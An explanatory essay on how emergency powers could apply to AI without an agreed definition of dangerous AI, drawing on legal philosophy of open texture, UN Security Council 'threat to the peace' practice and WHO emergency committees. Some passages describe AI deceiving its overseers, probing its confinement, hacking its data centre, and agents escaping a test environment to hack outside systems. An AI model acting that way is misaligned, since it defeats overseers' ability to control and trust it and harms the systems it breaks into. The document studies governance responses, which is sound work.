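# Emergency powers over AI when dangerous AI has no agreed definition

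## Triggers, determinations and open texture

An emergency power is one that a government or international body may use only after finding that a dangerous condition exists. Such powers are common in public health law, national security law and the law of the United Nations, and their drafters often named the danger without giving a test for recognising it. By late 2026, US officials were proposing similar powers over artificial intelligence. These pose an added difficulty because there is no agreement on when an AI system is dangerous enough to trigger them.

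*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a company's new model is speeding up the company's AI research roughly tenfold. Tests suggest that the model can almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it and can find new weaknesses in the software that confines it. It has occasionally taken steps to hack its own data centre, but these attempts look unmotivated, and it otherwise behaves like a helpful assistant. The evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. Suppose the company telephones a state official with this news, and she must decide that night whether to act. Her statute allows her to act in an "emergency" but does not define the term, so she has no test to apply.

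Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments settle such "red-lines" or "triggers" in advance. Acting on a decision is also difficult. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found that if the United States concluded tomorrow that an AI system had escaped control, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. Their analysis starts after someone has reached that conclusion. Reaching it is a separate problem, and a good deal of older law and philosophy bears on it.

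### The five parts of an emergency power

A by-law might allow a city engineer to close any bridge that is "unsafe". The trigger is the condition that must hold before she may act, here that the bridge is unsafe. The determination is her signed finding that it is unsafe. The measure is what she then orders, such as a ban on lorries or a full closure. Review happens when somebody else checks the finding or the order, for example when a haulage firm asks a court to set the closure aside. Termination is how the measure ends, either because she reopens the bridge after repairs or because the order reaches the by-law's thirty-day limit.

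People easily confuse the trigger with the determination that it has been met. A driver who spots a crack may be right that a bridge is unsafe, but closing it takes an engineer's signature. Similarly, when Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency on 2 December 2026, his declaration had no legal effect, whatever its merits, because only the president has the power to make one, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. The opposite case is more troubling, because a determination can take effect without a real emergency, just as the engineer's signature can close a sound bridge, at least until someone reviews it. When the trigger has no definition, much therefore depends on who makes the determination and what the reviewer may ask about it.

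A Californian proposal of November 2026 has all five parts. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the trigger would be compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans lose control of a model. State officials would make the determination and could order the model halted, or impose a milder measure if that were enough. The order would be binding immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and seek a temporary injunction. Officials would have to rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The recommendations need legislation, and California has no such power today.

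### Open texture

Now suppose that the bridge is sound, but its new steel cladding reflects the evening sun into the eyes of pilots landing at the airport nearby. People have used the phrase "unsafe bridge" for bridges that might collapse or throw somebody off, and that usage doesn't settle whether the phrase covers this one. Measuring the glare more exactly wouldn't settle it either.

A term has open texture when its existing meaning does not settle how it applies to unforeseen cases. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in "Verifiability" (1945), a paper against the theory that the meaning of a sentence is the method of checking it. He had called it *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. William Kneale suggested the English name, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023).

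Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a predicate *P* has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of *P* nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether *P* applies to *a*. Waismann's first example was a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or that comes back to life after dying. His second was a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but also emits a new kind of radiation. Waismann agreed that such things do not happen, but thought that their possibility was enough to give a term open texture.

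Shapiro and Roberts take one real example of open texture from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. For most of history, the woman who produced the ovum also carried the foetus and, adoption aside, reared the child, so "mother" covered all three roles. Reproductive medicine allowed different women to fill these roles, and no amount of study will show which of them is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that in many cases the ordinary use of a word similarly rests on presuppositions, and that its open texture becomes evident when one of them fails. Speakers can then decide whether the word applies to the new case, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Some open texture can remain after any of these changes.

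The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he discussed a rule that no vehicle may enter the park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether the rule covers bicycles, aeroplanes, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart attributed this uncertainty to two handicaps that legislators cannot escape. They do not know every combination of facts the future will bring, and so their aim is partly unsettled. The people who banned vehicles had decided to exclude cars and buses for the sake of quiet, but had not considered whether quiet also justified excluding children in toy cars. When such a case arises, someone must judge whether it resembles the plain cases closely enough in the respects that matter. Hart held that the answer is in effect a choice, even when it is a reasonable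 one.

Legislators could avoid the choice by fixing a few features of "vehicle" and applying them whatever the consequences. Hart granted that they would gain predictability, but "at the cost of blindly prejudging what is to be done" in cases they knew nothing about.

Lon Fuller thought Hart was too confident even about the plain cases of a rule against vehicles in a park. In their 1958 exchange in the *Harvard Law Review*, which *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) revisits, Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to exclude it. According to Schauer, Fuller took Hart to be deriving the core of a rule from the ordinary meaning of single words, and offered the truck as a counterexample. A trigger for emergency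 powers could cause a false alarm in the same way, because an AI model might fit every word of it while running on a disconnected laboratory machine and threatening nobody.

Scholars disagree about how far Hart and Waismann meant the same thing by "open texture". Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that they described different phenomena and that the loose English translation helped to hide this. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, holds that Waismann was concerned with extreme hypothetical cases, whereas Hart was mainly arguing, as a matter of policy, that officials ought to apply rules in a way that leaves room for judgment. If open texture is only a defect of language, drafters of an AI statute should remove as much of it as they can, but if Hart was right about policy, they should keep some of it.

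### What open texture is not

A vague term has borderline cases. A bridge may be slightly or very rusty, and "unsafe" has no sharp boundary between the two. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remove vagueness, but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of stipulating that a man is "tall" if he is at least 1.835 metres. The engineer could likewise call a bridge unsafe once its deck sags by forty millimetres, but that rule would not help her with the glare.

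An ambiguous term has two or more meanings, and the reader has to work out which one the drafter intended. If the by-law mentions a bridge "whose bearing has shifted", a navigator may take "bearing" to mean a compass direction, and an engineer may take it to mean the pad that supports the deck. Asking the drafter would usually resolve this, but it would not resolve the question about the glare, because the drafter had no intention about it.

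In deliberate delegation, drafters see a gap in the law and leave it for someone else to fill. A by-law that covers any bridge "unsafe in the opinion of the engineer" does this. Hart's examples were laws that require an industry to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, terms which an administrative body then defines for each trade. He noted that the body may first have to hold an inquiry and hear arguments. An emergency leaves little time for that, so the same official may decide what the word means and apply it within the hour.

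People can disagree about values even when their terms are perfectly clear and they know all the facts. Everyone may accept that a bridge has a one in ten thousand chance of collapsing this year, but a haulage firm may find that risk tolerable while parents at the school across the river do not.

Uncertainty about the facts is different from uncertainty about what a word means. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. An official deciding whether to use emergency powers over an AI model can face both. She does not know whether the model is deceiving its evaluators, which is a question of fact that better tests might answer. She also does not know whether a model that could deceive them, but so far has not, amounts to an "emergency", which is a question of meaning that testing the model will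 not answer.

### Rules and standards

A rule specifies in advance which facts call for which action, so the person applying it has little to judge. A standard names a quality, such as reasonableness or safety, and leaves that judgement until a case arises. For example, "close the bridge when the deck sags by forty millimetres" is a rule, while "close the bridge when it is unsafe" is a standard.

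Hart thought that rules work where one feature of a situation nearly always outweighs everything else. Legislators can forbid killing by rule, with a short list of exceptions such as self-defence, because so few circumstances change anyone's mind about it. They cannot do this for carelessness. Stopping, looking and listening before crossing a road is normally little trouble, but the delay could be dangerous when a driver is taking a bleeding man to hospital. The law therefore demands "due care", and people may learn only afterwards, from a court, what that required of them. Hart thought every legal system compromises between rules that people can safely apply to themselves and questions left open for an official to settle later.

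An undefined trigger names a kind of danger but gives no test for recognising it, which makes it a fairly extreme standard. Open texture is broader, since rules also have it in borderline cases.

### Why "dangerous AI" has all of these problems

Capabilities that might worry an official can appear after the legislature has passed the law. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, observe that nobody can anticipate all the ways AI could cause harm, or all the dangerous capabilities (things a system can do that would allow severe harm) behind them. A drafter who writes of "an AI system that escapes its operator's control" probably has a single system in mind, and that assumption may already be failing. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published in October 2026 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions the "swarms" of AI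 agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether a swarm counts as one escaped system, or many, or none because no single agent did very much, is a question like the one about the three mothers.

How dangerous a model is also depends on who is using it and which safeguards are in place, and the answer can change overnight if somebody removes those safeguards. Wasil and colleagues stress that skills such as strategic planning and software engineering serve both good and harmful purposes. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because it may answer questions about biology and still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. The term "dangerous" is therefore vague along several dimensions at once.

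Even "model" can mean either the file of trained parameters or the service that a company runs with it. An order to halt the service would not affect a stolen copy of the file.

The dispute over what counts as dangerous AI is also about values. Sanders told the Senate that he would rather be safe than sorry. The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* replied that such precaution would eliminate the best outcomes along with the worst. The two sides disagree about some facts too, but a sharper definition would not reconcile them, because they would disagree about where to set the threshold. Governments negotiating a treaty would have the same disagreement on a larger scale. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review deal with malicious use and malfunction, including loss of control, but do not directly apply to harm to jobs or global inequality,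 which a poor country might well consider more pressing dangers.

### Four degrees of definition

Legislators who want an emergency power over AI can settle more or less of this beforehand. The by-law on bridges could take four forms, in order of how much its drafters decide in advance:

1. No definition. The engineer may close a bridge that is "unsafe", and the text stops there. The UN Security Council's power to act on a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the UN Charter is of this type.
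2. Criteria applied by a body. A panel must consider the age of the bridge, its load and the state of its steel, and then judge whether it is unsafe. The panel has to address each point, but nothing fixes how much each one weighs.
3. A list with a residual clause. The engineer may close a bridge after a flood, a fire, a collision "or any other event that makes it unsafe". The listed events are fairly easy to recognise. The catch-all phrase at the end, the residual clause, brings back much of the freedom of the first form.
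4. A numerical threshold. The engineer must close the bridge when the deck sags by forty millimetres. For AI the number might be the amount of computation that went into training a model.

Each step down the list moves some of the choice from an official who can see the case to drafters who could not. This makes the power more predictable but also more likely to misfire, so the order is not a ranking by merit. Even the fourth form leaves some open texture. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts already disagree about whether a computing threshold should count only a model's initial training or also the computation that developers spend on improving and running it afterwards.

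## "Threat to the peace": the Security Council's undefined trigger

If the United Nations Security Council finds a "threat to the peace", it can order sanctions against a country or authorise a war. The UN Charter of 1945 does not define the phrase. The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

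### From a finding to a binding order

The trigger is in Article 39 of the Charter, under which the Council "shall determine the existence of any threat to the peace, breach of the peace ...". It then "shall make recommendations, or decide what measures shall be taken" under Articles 41 and 42, "to maintain or restore international peace and security".

Suppose that copies of an AI model are attacking hospital computers around the world from a data centre in a small country, and the government there refuses to switch it off. The Council could proceed as follows:

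1. Any UN member can bring the matter to the Council. Putting it on the agenda is a procedural question, which needs nine votes out of fifteen and which no state can veto.
2. The Council determines that a threat to the peace exists. Under Article 27 this takes nine votes in favour, and a single vote against by a permanent member defeats it. The article requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", but the Council has long let a resolution pass when one of them abstains, and the International Court of Justice accepted that practice in 1971.
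3. Under Article 40 the Council may first call on the parties to take provisional steps, such as disconnecting the data centre while inspectors visit.
4. Under Article 41 it may order measures short of force. The Charter's examples include cutting trade, diplomatic relations and "means of communication".
5. Under Article 42, if such measures have failed or would be inadequate, it may use force. States never concluded the agreements that would have given the Council troops of its own, so it authorises willing states to act.

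The Council usually makes the determination and orders the measure in the same resolution. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 puts that duty above their other treaties. A neighbour that had promised by treaty to keep the data centre online would still have to cut it off. But if the Council only "urges" or "calls upon" states to do something, they are usually free to refuse.

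### Why the drafters left the words open

At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Bolivia and the Philippines proposed lists of acts that would count as aggression, such as invading another country. The committee responsible for the chapter rejected the proposals. Its report argued that advances in the techniques of war made it very difficult to define every case. Any list would be incomplete, so the Council might take unlisted acts less seriously, and an aggressor could design its conduct around the gaps. A list could also push the Council into imposing sanctions too early for the acts it included. The committee therefore left to the Council "the entire decision" about what counted as a threat, a breach or an act of aggression.

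The point about techniques of war soon looked prudent. About six weeks after the delegates signed the Charter, the United States bombed Hiroshima with an atomic weapon that very few of them can have known about.

Most of this debate concerned aggression, which the General Assembly eventually defined in 1974. The definition lists acts of aggression but allows the Council to find that other acts qualify too. States never adopted even an open-ended definition like this for "threat to the peace".

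### How the phrase grew

The Council seldom found a threat to the peace during the Cold War. It did so over the fighting in Palestine in 1948, white-ruled Southern Rhodesia in 1966 and South Africa's acquisition of arms in 1977. In resolution 748, of March 1992, it found one in the Libyan government's failure to show by concrete actions that it had renounced terrorism.

Bombs destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland in 1988 and a French one over Niger in 1989, killing 440 people. Investigators suspected Libyan agents, and in January 1992 the Council urged Libya to meet American, British and French requests, which included handing over two suspects. Libya did not hand them over, and ten weeks later the Council determined that Libya's failure to show "by concrete actions" that it had renounced terrorism, and to answer those requests fully, was a threat to international peace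 and security. The Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country. Ten members voted in favour, and five, including China, abstained.

Libya had meanwhile gone to the International Court of Justice, where it argued that a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft allowed it to try the suspects at home. The court voted eleven to five against interim protection because resolution 748 appeared to prevail over the treaty under Article 103.

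Resolution 748 concerned one government and two bombings. Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, was much more general. A few months earlier, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad through a private network. The main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons dealt chiefly with governments and did little about dealers or terrorists. The Council affirmed that the proliferation of these weapons and their means of delivery "constitutes a threat to international peace and security". It named no culprit and gave no indication of when the threat would be over.

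The measures were closer to a statute than to sanctions. Every state had to stop supporting non-state actors that sought such weapons, and to adopt and enforce laws forbidding non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use them, or to help or finance an attempt. States also had to account for the relevant materials, guard them, and control borders and exports. The Council gave states six months to make a first report to a new committee. It set up the committee for two years and has kept renewing it, most recently until November 2032. The duties have no end date.

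The Council defined the terms of its measures more carefully than it defined their trigger. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. It defines "related materials" as items that treaties or national control lists already cover and that could help to make the weapons or their means of delivery. But the Council did not specify what makes a national law "appropriate" and "effective", which left governments much to decide.

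India, which was not on the Council, objected before the vote that the Council was taking on a legislative role the Charter had not given it. Pakistan, which was a member, had similar doubts but voted in favour. States normally accept a new general duty by signing a treaty, but here fifteen governments were legislating for about 190. Supporters replied that a treaty would take years to negotiate and would not bind the states that stayed out, which might be the ones that mattered. The Council had already imposed general counter-terrorism duties in resolution 1373 of 2001.

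The Council extended the phrase beyond human wrongdoing in September 2014, after Ebola had killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa. In resolution 2177 it determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. Its reasoning still depended on the risk of human conflict. Liberia and Sierra Leone had recently come out of civil wars, and members feared that an uncontained epidemic would bring unrest and undo the peace. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, but it only called on states to lift travel restrictions and send help. It did not invoke Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that begins with Article 39. In resolution 2532 of 2020, the Council used weaker words for COVID-19, finding the pandemic "likely to endanger" peace and security, a phrase from the Charter's chapter on settling disputes.

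In December 2021 Russia vetoed a Security Council draft resolution on climate change and security. Ireland and Niger had put forward the draft, which asked the Secretary-General to build climate-related security risks into the UN's work on preventing conflict. It would have imposed no sanctions, and 113 states sponsored it. Twelve members voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Russia and India argued that climate policy belonged in the UN climate negotiations, where all states take part, and that the Council would turn a scientific and economic question into a security one.

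The interests of the permanent members explain the Council's different responses to Ebola and climate change much better than the wording of Article 39 does. An outbreak is sudden and regional while climate change is slow and global, but this doesn't account for the difference, because the Council had treated proliferation, which is also slow and global, as a threat without difficulty.

### The limits in *Tadić*

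John Foster Dulles, who had advised the American delegation at San Francisco, wrote in 1950 that the Council was "a law unto itself". In 1993 the Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, after finding that the war there threatened the peace. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of atrocities, challenged Dulles's view in 1995 when he told the tribunal that the Council had no power to create it.

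The tribunal's appeals chamber decided that it could examine the question, then ruled against him. It held that aggression is fairly open to legal analysis, while a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept". But the Council does not have "a totally unfettered discretion", because its finding must at least stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter. The judges did not have to define that limit, since the armed conflict under way in Bosnia satisfied Article 39 on any reading. They also held that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, so the Council could set up a court even though the article does not mention courts.

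These limits would exclude a finding made in bad faith, such as one meant to cripple a rival's computer-chip industry. They would hardly ever exclude an honest mistake, because the Council could support almost any finding by citing the Charter's first purpose, to maintain peace and security.

It is also unclear who could enforce the limits. In 1971 the International Court of Justice denied that it had a general power to review the Council's decisions, although it considered objections to them in the same case. Judge Christopher Weeramantry, dissenting in the Libyan case, thought that a determination under Article 39 was "entirely within the discretion of the Council". In 1997 judges at the tribunal for Rwanda refused to review such a determination because it rested on political judgements unsuited to a court. The *Tadić* judges could consider whether the Council had stayed within its limits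 only because their own jurisdiction depended on the answer, and a government under sanctions may never find a court in that position.

Governments can also resist by refusing to comply. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the flight ban on Libya that September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country. The two governments agreed to one in August.

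### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, where China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. In October 2024, all fifteen members agreed on a presidential statement, which the Council's president issues on behalf of the whole Council. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, the members promised to consider scientific advances more systematically, but they did not find that any of these advances threatened the peace. The United States convened a second formal meeting on AI in December 2024.

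In September 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Council that AI could end up irreversibly outside anyone's control, and advised planning for this even if the probability was small (United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). At the same meeting, Russia questioned how such a broad theme related to the Council's mandate. That December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised in a joint statement to keep following AI's implications for international peace and security. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the four took no position on how to govern AI, which reflected disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in it.

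The meeting of 23 September 2026 had a narrower subject. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, calls it the Council's first on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of control. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) quotes the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, as saying France called the meeting because of that summer's incidents. France also argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit.

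Bengio told the Security Council, "This council faces an unprecedented threat," using the Charter's word "threat", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe. He also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and a fast system for classifying incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of biological weapons and of losing control over advanced models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for agreements against using AI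 to develop such weapons, stronger verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. States could act on all of these proposals without any finding under Article 39.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that dialogue in the Council "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted each country to regulate for itself and the Council to help share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, favoured better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI, but also accused "certain major Powers" of pursuing digital hegemony. Russia held that states should decide at the national level how to keep AI under human control, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

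No determination, draft resolution or presidential statement on loss of control or frontier AI appears to have followed by early December 2026. An informal expert group on technology, peace and security did meet for the first time on 18 November, and six days later the Council debated technology and conflict, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported. In that debate, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named military uses, disinformation and an "uncontrolled race" as the main AI risks to peace, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. El Balad's *الصين* reports that Fu supported a central role for the UN but warned against stretching the concept of national security too far. A government with that concern has a reason to distrust an undefined trigger even if it supports the institution that can use it.

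### Three kinds of AI danger

If a government let an AI system choose targets for missiles along a tense border, Article 39 would easily cover the case, because it applies to dangers as well as attacks. In 2006 the Council found that a North Korean nuclear test threatened peace and security, even though the test had hit nobody. It would be harder for the Council to explain why this system is a threat when many armies use AI, because states have no agreed standard for which uses are dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how talks on military AI spread across several UN forums in 2025. In November 2026, about 100 countries tried and failed to open negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons. The Council would probably have to base its finding on the border crisis and treat the AI as one factor that made it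 worse.

If a terrorist group used a company's model to design a pathogen, Resolution 1540 would cover part of the case, since it requires states to prohibit non-state actors from making biological weapons and others from assisting them. It less clearly covers the model itself. A file of trained parameters would count as "related materials" only if a treaty or a national control list covered it, so a state that had never listed such files could argue that it had no duty to guard them. The Council could settle this with a new resolution. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that in November India called misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors "a matter of grave concern". AI-assisted fraud would be much harder to call a threat to the peace, because ordinary crime does not threaten international peace merely by crossing a border.

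The last possibility is a system that acts on its own. The Council called the Ebola epidemic a threat to the peace, so it is hard to object that such a threat must be caused by people. But the Council's concern was the unrest the epidemic might cause in fragile countries, and the intrusion at Hugging Face caused nothing comparable. An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government website, which could have caused friction between the United States and Australia, though they are close allies. If a system were copying itself through power grids in several countries, few governments would dispute that it was a threat. Article 39 gives officials no guidance on a model that could do this but has not yet done so.

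The Council's orders bind states, so it also could not command an AI directly. It would have to order governments to shut down computers on their territory, including any that held copies of the AI the governments had not found. *Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 report by the Center on International Cooperation, traces much of the Council's difficulty with AI to its design, which assumes that actors can be identified and conduct can be attributed to them.

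### Could the Council already act?

The argument that it could needs no amendment to the Charter:

1. The Council may find "any" threat to the peace, whatever technology causes it.
2. In practice it has found threats that were general, non-military or without a human author.
3. Some AI dangers resemble those threats closely enough.
4. Article 41 permits measures that would help, such as duties to report incidents, to pass laws or to disconnect systems.
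5. Articles 25 and 103 oblige every UN member to comply.

So the Council could act on AI tomorrow, without a treaty and without a definition of dangerous AI.

The first premise is strong. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes the Charter as technology-neutral, because its main provisions on force and security concern effects rather than means. It also treats determinations under Article 39 as political judgements that leave the Council much latitude. The fourth premise is plausible too, since some lawyers read the Charter's phrase "other means of communication" as covering digital networks, although its drafters were thinking of telegraphs and radio. The second premise is true but supports the argument less than it seems to, because the Ebola finding came with no binding order and the Council's most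 general measures remain its most contested.

Most of the disagreement is about the third. Someone who expects a loss of control to be sudden and irreversible will think that waiting for visible harm defeats the purpose of a power to act on threats. Resolution 1540 supports this view, because the Council acted before any terrorist group had acquired a nuclear weapon. A sceptic can answer that everyone knew what such a weapon would do, while experts still dispute whether current AI systems could escape control for long. Article 39 doesn't settle the matter, because it sets no minimum probability for a threat.

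The legal objection is that the Council lacks the competence to make general rules for an industry. On this view, it can police particular crises, but general rules need the consent of the states they bind. India made this argument against resolution 1540, and Russia's doubts about AI as a theme for the Council are similar. If any technology with severe possible effects is a threat to the peace, the Council can regulate nearly everything, and the domestic jurisdiction that the Charter reserves to states means little. The objection is strongest against permanent rules on how companies train models and much weaker against an emergency order about one identified system, which looks like the policing that even critics of resolution 1540 accept. States have also weakened the objection by reporting to the resolution 1540 committee for two decades, during which the Council has kept renewing the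 committee's mandate.

The political objection is harder to answer, because the United States and China lead the world in AI and each can veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on findings under Article 39. The United States could therefore veto a finding about an American company's model. A permanent member could also block the ending of a measure already in force (the "reverse veto"), which gives the others a reason to hesitate before agreeing to any measure.

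*Aware but Unwired* lists the undeveloped link between AI and Article 39 as one of five gaps in the Council's practice, and recommends that members clarify it. It reports no consensus among the permanent members for a new subsidiary body on AI, and predicts that those developing military AI will resist its regulation. A clarification would have some value, since a government could cite it at the start of a crisis instead of arguing from the Ebola precedent. But it would revive the worry raised at San Francisco that the Council would neglect whatever the text left out, and it could not bind a permanent member's vote.

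A veto is not inevitable. The United States would only have to abstain, as China did over Libya, and all five permanent members voted for resolution 1540 because none wanted private groups to have weapons of mass destruction. A resolution against AI-assisted biological weapons would appeal to the same interest, and it is close to the narrow agreement Amodei proposed. A finding that a leading company had lost control of its own model would be much less likely to pass, unless the company's home government wanted help. The two leading AI powers have so far turned to each other over incidents of that kind, reaching a bilateral deal in the same season as the Council's meeting.

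## Broad criteria applied by an expert committee

The International Health Regulations, a 2005 treaty that binds nearly every state, allow the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" when an outbreak threatens several countries. The regulations specify more in advance than the UN Charter does with the phrase "threat to the peace", but they set no numerical thresholds, and a committee of experts advises on each case. Several proposals for AI emergencies copy parts of this arrangement.

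### The definition and the four questions

Under the regulations, such an emergency is an "extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The regulations do not explain what makes an event extraordinary. By definition, an outbreak counts only once the director-general has found that it meets these conditions, so strictly speaking there can be no emergency that the director-general has missed.

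Before any of this, somebody has to tell the WHO about the outbreak. Annex 2 of the regulations deals with that step. A country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza. For other events, its health officials work through four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
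4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The questions have equal weight, so even a mild disease must be reported if it is unusual and likely to cross a border. The annex gives examples under each question, such as whether the number of cases is large for the place and season, but officials must still judge what is "serious" or "significant".

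The two-out-of-four rule applies only to notification. To declare an emergency, the director-general must consider what the affected country reports, the Annex 2 questions, the advice of an Emergency Committee, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to traffic. The regulations don't specify how to weigh these factors.

The director-general picks the committee's members from a roster of experts, and at least one should be an expert nominated by the affected country. The committee meets in private and publishes a statement afterwards. Its advice doesn't bind the director-general, who makes the final determination. The measures are weaker than the Security Council's, because the director-general can only issue recommendations, which governments may ignore. In practice a declaration attracts money and attention, and sometimes leads governments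 to impose the travel bans that the WHO advises against.

### How far the criteria bind

In August 2018 the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced an Ebola outbreak in the east of the country. The committee advised against declaring an emergency that October, and again in April and June 2019. By the June meeting more than 2,000 people had caught the disease, and infected members of one family had carried it into Uganda. The committee accepted that this was an emergency for Congo and the region, but said it did not meet all the criteria for an international one. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, said there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. Members feared that neighbouring countries would close their borders and damage the economy of a region already at war. The committee changed its advice in July, after a case in Goma, a city of nearly two million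 people on the Rwandan border, and the director-general declared an emergency.

The June decision is hard to defend on the text of the definition. The disease had spread to another state and plainly needed a coordinated response, and nothing in the definition concerns whether a declaration would help. The committee's defenders can reply that the director-general has to consider disruption to traffic, and that it would be perverse to ignore disruption that the declaration itself would cause. This is a reasonable argument about what a good official should do, but it turns the determination from a finding about the outbreak into a judgement about whether the measure is worthwhile. An outbreak can meet the definition even when a declaration isn't worthwhile, so a government that reads "not an emergency" can't tell whether it is being given a finding about the outbreak or a judgement about the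 declaration.

The committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had confirmed fewer than 600 cases and a handful of travellers had taken the virus abroad. Its members were divided. Some thought it was too early for a declaration, complained that they could only choose between an emergency and no emergency, and suggested an intermediate level of alert. A week later, the number of cases had risen more than tenfold and people who had not been to China were catching the virus. The committee advised a declaration, and the director-general made it on 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), which the WHO's member states had asked for, concluded in *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. It also found that many governments did little for weeks after the declaration,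 so an earlier one might not have changed much.

On 23 July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus became the first WHO director-general to declare an emergency without the committee's support. The emergency was over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox. The committee had advised against a declaration in June and failed to agree in July, when Tedros said that nine members were against and six in favour. By then more than 16,000 people in about 75 countries had caught the disease, but only five had died. Most of the patients were men who had sex with men. Members who opposed a declaration pointed to the low severity and feared stigma, while those in favour thought the outbreak met the definition and that the WHO had a duty to use every tool it had.

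Tedros acted within his powers, but the criteria had done little to settle the question. Fifteen experts applied the same definition to the same data and split nine to six, mostly over how to weigh facts that none of them disputed.

Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) read 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks for *An Analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency of International Concern Designations*. For each statement, they recorded how the committee explained its reasoning and which of the three parts of the definition of an international emergency it relied on (an extraordinary event, a risk to other states through spread, and a possible need for a coordinated response). They found that committees interpreted these criteria vaguely and inconsistently, and often did not say which ones an outbreak had met. The meetings are private, so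 the committees may have reasoned more consistently than their statements show.

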